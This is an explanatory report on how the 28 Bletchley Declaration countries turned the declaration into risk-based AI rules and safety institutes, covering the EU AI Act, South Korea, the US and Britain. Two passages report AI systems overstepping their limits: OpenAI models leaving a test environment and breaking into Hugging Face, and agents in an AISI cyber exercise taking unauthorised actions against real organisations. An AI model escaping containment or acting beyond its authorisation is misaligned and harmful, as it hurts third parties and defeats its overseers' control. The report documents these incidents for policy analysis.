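# Did the Bletchley Declaration countries adopt risk-based AI policies and cooperate on them?

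## What the Bletchley Declaration asked of national policy

The Bletchley Declaration is a statement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) that 28 countries and the European Union agreed to on 1 November 2023. They did so at the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting that the British government held at Bletchley Park in England. About 150 people attended, including government leaders and ministers, company executives, academics and civil society figures, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The UK government's list of confirmed guests, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Tencent, the United Nations and several universities. Both the United States and China took part.

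Most of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, concerns frontier AI. The term covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and some narrow systems that could do comparable harm. The countries saw two sources of danger: deliberate misuse, and loss of control over systems that do not do what people intend. They worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed on an agenda with two items. The first was to identify risks of shared concern and build scientific evidence about them. The second covers each government's domestic policy and its cooperation with other governments, but it is worded so loosely that it is hard to judge whether the countries have kept to it.

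### The second agenda item

The key promise in the Declaration is "building respective risk-based policies across our countries to ensure safety". Nearly every phrase of the promise limits it. Governments would build these policies "in light of such risks" and "collaborating as appropriate", and they recognised that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

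"Respective" means that each country makes its own policy. Nobody at Bletchley agreed to a common rulebook or a joint regulator. Many participants wanted national frameworks to be interoperable, meaning roughly that a company could satisfy several countries without starting afresh in each. According to the UK government's summary, they did not think this required uniform rules. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU repeated the risk-based commitment and added interoperability to it, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit*.

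"As appropriate" leaves each government to decide with whom it works, and on what. Some used this freedom the day after the Declaration, when ten countries and the EU, without China, India or Brazil, met ten AI companies and agreed to collaborate on testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, describes them as working with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities". The practical work on testing thus went to a smaller group than the one behind the Declaration, which had included China.

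The clause on differing approaches also means that a government does not break its word merely by issuing voluntary guidance where its neighbour passed a law.

The countries also listed four means, all of which a government could pursue without new legislation. The first is more transparency from the developers of frontier AI, which elsewhere in the text covers their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had published safety policies on 27 October, just before the summit. The second and third are evaluation metrics, which score what a model can do, and tools for safety testing. The fourth is public sector capability and scientific research, which in practice means officials and scientists who can examine a model themselves. Britain presented its new AI Safety Institute at the summit as a first contribution.

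The Bletchley Declaration sets no deadline, and the countries did not promise to report on their progress or appoint anyone to check it. The only future date it mentions is 2024, when they hoped to meet again. The declaration is also not legally binding. O'Keeffe (2023), in a lawyer's comment titled *The Bletchley Declaration*, called it voluntary and without "legislative teeth". It is what international lawyers call soft law, the non-binding principles, codes and declarations that states use when a treaty would take too long. Guruparan (2021), in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, wrote that multilateral treaties usually take decades.

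"Signatory" is a loose term here, because the official page carries no signatures, only a list under the words "The countries represented were". Early counts of that list ranged from 27 to 29. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a week after the summit, the government said that 28 governments had signed, and the Australian Government also described Australia as a signing country. New Zealand was a confirmed guest on 31 October, but three days later RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) reported that it had not signed because nobody had represented it there. It joined on 23 October 2024. Chile was missing from the guest list but is on the Declaration.

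### Two ways of measuring risk

A risk-based policy places stricter demands on AI systems and models with higher assessed risk. European lawmakers wrote this idea into the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Under the Act's *Recital 26*, the type and content of the rules should follow "the intensity and scope of the risks". *Risk levels*, published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, defines risk here as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and lists spam filters and computer games as examples of AI that faces few rules or none.

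None of this requires a law. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts the EU's binding tiers with the voluntary guidance the United States has favoured and the classification tools of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. All three approaches match effort to risk, and the Declaration's wording allows each of them.

The choice of what to measure matters more. Use-based tiers sort AI systems by their intended purpose. According to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, the European Commission's original proposal took this approach. Under such a scheme, a program that ranks job applicants faces stricter rules than one that recommends films, even if both use the same model.

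Capability thresholds sort models by how powerful they are, regardless of their intended use. A regulator sets a level of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model) or measured ability, and models above it face extra requirements. Participants at Bletchley discussed a strict version, in which a model that crossed a threshold would have to pass through "gates" before release, with its developer proving that it was safe. They left the idea for later meetings.

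Each method has gaps. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and its worst uses may be ones its developer never planned, so a list of uses can fail to cover it. Compute is only a proxy for danger. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, doubt in *Regulating the AI Frontier* that a pure compute threshold will be a complete solution over the longer term, since new development methods may use compute differently or use less of it. The Center for Data Innovation wants the US Congress to have a federal body draw up a definition based on relevant capabilities instead, and update it regularly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers as companies, rather than using models or uses as the trigger.

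### Which risks are "such risks"?

The choice of method matters for Bletchley because the declaration limits its agenda to "addressing frontier AI risk", and "such risks" in the second agenda item refers to the "AI safety risks of shared concern" in the first. On this reading, a country that has only classified hiring software has a risk-based policy in the ordinary sense but not the kind the declaration asked for, because a rule about screening job applications does not address a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The chair's summary supports this reading, as it reports a consensus that governments needed more risk-based action "to build safe frontier AI".

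The text also supports a broader reading, in which the second agenda item covers risk-based policies for AI in general and the hiring law counts. Earlier in the Declaration, the countries wrote about housing, employment, health and justice, resolved to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI", and added that national regulation could include "classifications and categorisations of risk". That passage has the same formula about national circumstances and legal frameworks as the agenda item, so the drafters may well have had the same sort of policy in mind. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*, an account from the time, also read the item this way.

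The narrower reading fits the sentence better. The earlier passage is also weaker, since countries "should consider" proportionate regulation, which "could include" sorting AI by risk. They then turn to frontier AI and resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on it. But the broader reading is also plausible, and several governments' records look much better under it.

Three tests follow from the text:

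1. Do the country's demands on AI scale with risk? Voluntary guidance counts here as well as law. A strategy that only promotes AI does not count, and neither does a rule that treats every system alike.
2. Do those demands reach frontier models? The narrower reading requires this and the broader one does not.
3. Did the country work with others on them? Joint testing or shared methods would count. A seat at a summit is not enough.

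The second test demands more of some countries than others because few have a company that builds frontier models. In the testing statement of 2 November, governments took on a role in making sure outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", while countries where the models are only used kept their own responsibility to protect their citizens. Kenya or Chile could therefore pass with a rule for models on its market, and the lack of such a rule there is weaker evidence of a failure to act than it would be in the United States or China.

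### Policies that came before the Declaration

A country can pass every test even if neither the Declaration nor the summit influenced its policy. Anyone can check conformity, meaning that a country's conduct matches the text, against laws and dates. Causation, meaning that the text or the summit led to the conduct, is harder to show because it requires some evidence that the government would otherwise have acted differently, and such evidence is scarce. At the summit, participants presented frameworks that they already had or were preparing, including those of the EU, the United States and China. The Australian Government said that the Declaration "complements" its existing work, which is a fair description of conformity without causation.

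The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of a risk-based design that the 2023 Bletchley summit cannot explain. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and that November the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (2021) described its four levels, from unacceptable risk down to minimal. The Act as adopted in 2024 also has a category that the original four levels lacked, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats as one of several attempts to single out the most advanced AI. This category is the part of the Act closest to the Declaration's "such risks", but the dates alone cannot settle whether the summit influenced it.

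China's rules for public generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, eleven weeks before the summit. These rules, the Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), already called for "graded management by category". If the idea came from abroad, the EU is the more likely source. Han Kun Law (2023), a Chinese firm, suggested in July 2023 that the EU's draft AI Act may have inspired it.

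The American case is closer. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. The order's central term is "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

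Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. They had to disclose their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in between eleven and twelve days. The order did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model. It directed the State Department to lead work with other countries on common regulatory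 principles.

The order passes all three tests on paper, but the Declaration cannot have caused it. The summit may have influenced its timing. In its fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the White House said that the order's actions "support and complement" the summit, but it also listed the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Global Partnership on AI and talks at the United Nations, so the summit was one diplomatic occasion among several. The White House also said that officials had consulted 20 countries and the EU beforehand. Eighteen of the 20 were Bletchley countries, but China was not among the 20.

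President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked executive actions. The Declaration did not legally prevent this. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed a narrower order, Executive Order 14409. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though the emphasis has moved from safety to security and developers' participation is voluntary. The new order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets a capability threshold for frontier models: the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones are "covered frontier models" based on their measured cyber abilities. Developers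 may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order does not provide for cooperation with other governments.

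## Which countries adopted risk-based rules

By December 2026, seven of the 28 Bletchley countries had a law in force that sorts AI by risk and sets binding duties based on that risk. Six of them (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) are covered by the EU's AI Act. The seventh, South Korea, has its own law. The other 21 have only narrower rules, unfinished bills, guidance or strategies. They include the United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies.

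### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, which make up the highest of the Act's four risk levels for AI systems. They include social scoring and the untargeted scraping of photographs to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, followed on 2 December 2026.

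The next level covers high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is on a list that includes sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Its provider must manage risks, keep documentation, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. Below this level, chatbot users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. For most other systems, there are no new requirements.

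The Act sets different rules for general-purpose models, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's revoked order, and the European Commission is reviewing it, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Releasing a model openly does not exempt its developer from these extra duties, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

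Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove their compliance another way.

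These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

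It is doubtful that companies tell regulators enough. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter whose signatories warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including training compute figures.

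The EU passes the first two tests because its requirements increase with risk and cover frontier models. However, one large part of the Act does not yet apply.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

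The European Parliament voted on this change on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the regulation's footnotes. The consumer organisation BEUC announced the Council's vote the same day in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May, probably a slip for 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

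The official reasons for the delay include a lack of technical standards. A harmonised standard sets out steps that engineers can follow to meet a legal duty such as "manage risks", and providers who follow it are presumed to comply with that duty. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce a set by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. European Parliament Research counted one published standard by October 2026, on quality management. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

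Several European rights groups think the EU should not have reopened the law. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises their joint analysis, objects that potentially harmful systems can now stay on the market longer without the safeguards. It also warns that rewriting a law before it applies sets a precedent, giving companies that dislike a law a second chance to weaken it. The longer paper, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), adds that the change emboldens industry lobbying.

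The Act's grace period for older products strengthens the first objection. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it may keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. With sixteen more months, providers can therefore keep more systems exempt from the rules, some of them for years.

Defenders of the delay reply that companies could not sensibly meet duties that nobody had yet spelled out. The reason given in the regulation is milder, that starting on time would have raised costs too much. Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act for the European Parliament, had already disputed the emphasis on standards when the Commission proposed the delay. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025) pointed out that standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance without them,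 whereas the Act cannot work without national authorities to enforce it. Those authorities were late too. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact, a step due in August 2025, according to 高.

Missing standards made compliance expensive and uncertain, but not impossible. A better excuse is that many governments were not ready to enforce the law. That reflects badly on them, because at Bletchley they had listed public sector capability among the means of making AI safe. More time may not help much. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Act's faults lie in its design, for instance in standards meant to fit hospitals, schools and police forces alike.

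The delay matters less for the Bletchley commitment than the dispute suggests, because it did not change the start date of the systemic-risk rules, the part of the Act closest to the Declaration's concern. If the commitment is read more broadly, the delay matters more, because it affects the high-risk class, which is central to the Act's use-based scheme.

### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. ZwillGen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of duties: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and wider duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. The high-impact class resembles the EU's high-risk class and covers uses such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions. The safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI, whose developers must identify and reduce risks throughout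 a system's life and monitor for accidents. A system that is both high-impact and high-performance must meet both sets of duties, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* reports that South Korea's compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall below that threshold but still be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU rules.

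On paper, South Korea passes the first two tests as clearly as the EU does, but its penalties are much weaker. Fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and officials prefer corrective orders, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. The law also has a grace period of at least a year. AlgeriaTech says this pauses only fines and that investigations are still possible, but the US government's International Trade Administration reports that the Korean ministry is generally deferring investigations too, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The ministry wanted an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to ministry documents quoted in IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

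Ten months into the AI Basic Act, companies were still unsure what it required of them. At an event in Seoul on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said the Act leaves unclear who owes which duties and lacks procedures for assigning blame when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). On 6 November, the government's AI strategy committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws first, rather than start again with a new statute, and to legislate separately for defence and security, which the Act leaves out (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

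Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which does not sort AI into risk classes, in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the Act has no penalties. Japan counts as having a risk-based policy mainly because of its AI Guidelines for Business, voluntary guidance from April 2024 that recommends matching precautions to risk and includes extra advice for developers of advanced systems.

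China's rules are binding, but they are based on a different idea of risk. The 2023 measures on generative AI do not cover models that companies use only internally. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers and platforms have also had to label AI-generated content with both visible marks and hidden data in the file.

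These rules scale with risk, but they are triggered by influence over the public, not by whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A frontier model behind a popular chatbot therefore has to comply. China addresses weapons misuse mostly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document published in September 2024 and revised a year later, which also covers loss of control. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks but sets no threshold for models. China therefore passes the first test but only partly passes the second.

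### The United States

The United States has no general federal AI statute. Its main instrument for frontier models is Trump's Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates "covered frontier models", and developers may give the government early access to them. The director bases the choice on a classified benchmark, built by a small group of national security officials, that measures how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. After the government has had access for up to 30 days, the models go to "trusted partners", a group meant to include firms that run critical infrastructure.

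The order passes the first two tests because what the government asks of a developer depends on its model's measured ability. But the measurement covers only cyber capability, one of the three dangers named in Biden's order.

Outsiders cannot judge the threshold either, because the administration withheld the framework from the public after completing it in August 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody with the necessary expertise can catch errors. The federation proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres, with government agencies keeping the final decision.

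The arrangement is legally voluntary, and developers need no permit. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls it a "de facto AI model licensing system". The label makes sense as a description of the pressure on companies, since few developers would want to refuse a government examination and then release a model that the NSA has singled out as dangerous. It is hard to tell how free the choice is while the framework remains secret.

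Binding American rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The public gets more information under this law than in the EU, where much of the equivalent paperwork goes to the AI Office. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

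These state laws are weak evidence that the United States acted on the Bletchley Declaration. The federal government made the commitment, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

Congress could still close the gap. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which was law on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest on releases because it would require approval before an advanced model comes out. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

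### Why Britain has no AI statute

The United Kingdom, which hosted the summit, has not legislated. In a March 2023 white paper, Rishi Sunak's government asked existing regulators to apply five general principles in their own fields, and argued that legislating too early could hold back innovation. Labour won the 2024 election and promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Ministers postponed the bill in 2025, amid worries about deterring investment and diverging from US policy.

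A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). Britain's demands on frontier developers therefore remain voluntary three years after Bletchley.

### The 28 countries compared

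The table sorts the countries by their strongest national measure. Each date is for the measure named, and where the date is old, the government may have adopted a stronger one since. The last column shows whether the measure includes specific requirements for frontier models.

| Country | Status | Main measure and date | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | Binding risk classes | EU AI Act, 2024, amended July 2026 | Yes, binding |
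| South Korea | Binding risk classes | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | Yes, binding |
| China | Binding rules without general classes | Generative AI measures, August 2023; labelling rules, September 2025 | Partly |
| Japan | Statute without classes | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Voluntary guidance |
| United States | Bills pending | Executive Order 14409, June 2026; three federal proposals, December 2026 | Voluntary; binding in California |
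| Brazil | Bill pending | Bill 2338, passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Yes, in the Senate's text |
| Chile | Bill pending | Government bill, May 2024 | No |
| Nigeria | Bill pending | Digital economy and e-governance bill, 2025 | Unclear |
| Philippines | Bill pending | Senate Bill 25, 2025 | Unclear |
| Türkiye | Bill pending | AI bill, June 2024 | No |
| Australia | Guidance or strategy only | National AI Plan, December 2025 | No |
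| Canada | Guidance or strategy only | Voluntary code on generative AI, September 2023 | Voluntary |
| India | Guidance or strategy only | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | No |
| Indonesia | Guidance or strategy only | Circular on AI ethics, December 2023 | No |
| Israel | Guidance or strategy only | Policy on AI regulation and ethics, December 2023 | No |
| Kenya | Guidance or strategy only | National AI Strategy, March 2025 | No |
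| Rwanda | Guidance or strategy only | National AI Policy, April 2023 | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Guidance or strategy only | AI Ethics Principles, September 2023 | No |
| Singapore | Guidance or strategy only | Generative AI framework, May 2024 | Voluntary |
| Switzerland | Guidance or strategy only | Government decision to draft a law, February 2025 | No |
| Ukraine | Guidance or strategy only | White paper, June 2024 | No |
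| United Arab Emirates | Guidance or strategy only | AI charter, 2024 | No |
| United Kingdom | Guidance or strategy only | White paper, March 2023 | Voluntary |

The policies in the last group vary widely. Saudi Arabia's principles are voluntary but count as risk-based because they sort AI into risk levels, while a strategy that mainly promotes AI does not count.

Canada and Australia both stepped back from binding rules after Bletchley. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that would have regulated "high-impact" systems, died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Canada still has the voluntary code and a directive requiring federal departments to take more precautions the more an automated decision affects people. In September 2024, Australia proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. Its National AI Plan of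 December 2025 dropped them in favour of existing laws and guidance.

India's guidelines recommend a risk assessment suited to Indian conditions, but their drafters concluded that the country did not need a separate AI law for now. Brazil's Senate passed a bill that bans some uses, regulates high-risk ones and places extra duties on general-purpose systems that pose systemic risk. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025. Chile's bill has four levels of risk, much like the EU's, but no separate class for the most capable models, so if it became law unchanged, Chile would pass the first test but fail the second.

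## What the national AI safety institutes can test

Besides making rules, governments can test AI models themselves, as the Bletchley Declaration encouraged. At least ten of the 28 Bletchley countries have an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models or develops ways to test them. Only Britain and the United States have published their own tests of frontier models that companies had not yet released, and neither can force a company to hand over a model.

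### How a government tests a model

An institute first needs access to a model. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but a developer can also give an institute a model before release, or with its safeguards switched off. Testers want the safeguards off so they can see what the model could do for someone who got around them.

The testers then give the model tasks. Some are questions with known answers, which a computer can mark. In others, the model tries to break into simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. Red-teamers also try to get past the model's safeguards with prompts. The institute then reports to the developer, its own government and sometimes the public.

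By December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had evaluated more than 30 models but had shared the results mainly with companies and within government, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government says the results help companies strengthen safeguards and decide what to release, but outsiders can rarely check this.

The tools are more open. In April 2024 AISI published Inspect, free software for running such tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes, including the American one, now use it. Inspect is probably the clearest success governments have had with the Declaration's "tools for safety testing".

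Testing differs from writing standards, which tell companies how to test or secure their models, and from enforcing the law, which requires the power to demand information and punish refusal. AISI mostly tests and does research. The US centre tests and helps to write voluntary standards. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act and may test models to do so.

### Britain, the United States and the EU

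| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre at NIST | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | Science department | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Budget | About £66 million a year (2025) | $10 million at first | About €46.5 million at first |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (2025) | Very small | Over 125 for all its tasks (2025) |
| Models before release | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by agreement | No general right |
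| Legal power to demand access | None | None | Yes, for models on the EU market |

The budgets are only roughly comparable because they cover different years and the AI Office has many duties besides frontier models. The American figure comes from a wiki, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Still, Britain spends far more on testing than its share of the AI industry would suggest.

Britain's weakness is that foreign companies own the best models. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) summarises a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. An American official defended this as standing policy, saying "they're American companies". *US reverses course on Britain’s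 testing of AI models* (2026), in The Straits Times, carried the Telegraph's 11 October report that the administration had dropped the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Companies release models so often that even a gap this short can mean missing several. Only legislation would give AISI a right to see them.

A government needs good security as well as good scientists to measure dangerous abilities. AISI had to make its own tests safer after AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*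 (2026).

The American centre is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified tests of national security risks. The NSA's director, not the centre, chooses which models Trump's June 2026 order covers.

The US centre's independence is in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials. A month later, the Associated Press found that staff had been told to report informally to a White House office, in a story PBS News carried as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the centre as "tiny" and without a permanent leader. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would establish the centre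 in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The EU AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these don't settle whether the provider is complying, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses, and can require it to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

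However, the Act largely exempts research and testing that a developer does before putting a model on the market. The Office can therefore usually compel access only after release, when the weights of an open model may already be on thousands of computers. It also depends on outside expertise. In 2025 the Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing risks such as weapons misuse and loss of control.

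### The other institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI. They cite a government announcement about forming an international network, which is weak evidence that each member has a working institute. A count of the bodies themselves gives ten countries in all: Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, Australia, India and China.

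The national AI safety institutes differ a lot. Japan's opened in February 2024 inside a public information technology agency and has concentrated on guides to evaluation and red-teaming. South Korea's opened in November 2024 at a state research institute and has a legal basis in the country's AI Basic Act. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, much of it for outside research.

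France's institute, INESIA, coordinates existing agencies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, instead of being a new agency itself. India's institute is also a network, and universities and other partners do the research. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, and by May 2026 it had agreed to share research findings with AISI, according to AISI's blog. Kenya belongs to the international network of institutes but has no comparable body, so it is not among the ten.

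China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a coalition of universities and state-backed laboratories that represents China in talks abroad, so it is less like a government test centre than AISI. But one member, Shanghai AI Laboratory, has tested leading Chinese and American models for dangerous abilities after their release. A looser count that includes this work would make China the third country to test frontier models itself. Most of the other countries have tested models mainly in joint exercises.

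### What the new names changed

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, on 3 June according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*.

The American body has since changed its name again, and NIST's page on it is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The likely cause is an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an era of super intelligence. NIST updated its general page on the subject the next day, and Reuters was using the centre's new name by 12 October, so the change almost certainly dates from the end of September or the first days of October.

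In June 2025 NIST (2025) described the centre's purpose as "securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The current page has the same phrase with "SI" in place of "AI", so the new name does not mean that the centre now studies only machines more intelligent than people.

The earlier renamings mattered more. The British government said in 2025 that its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected to the loss of work on bias. The American centre's remit lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of "demonstrable risks" and leaves out discrimination, jobs and loss of control. The remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, even though the centre is supposed to judge that technology's risks.

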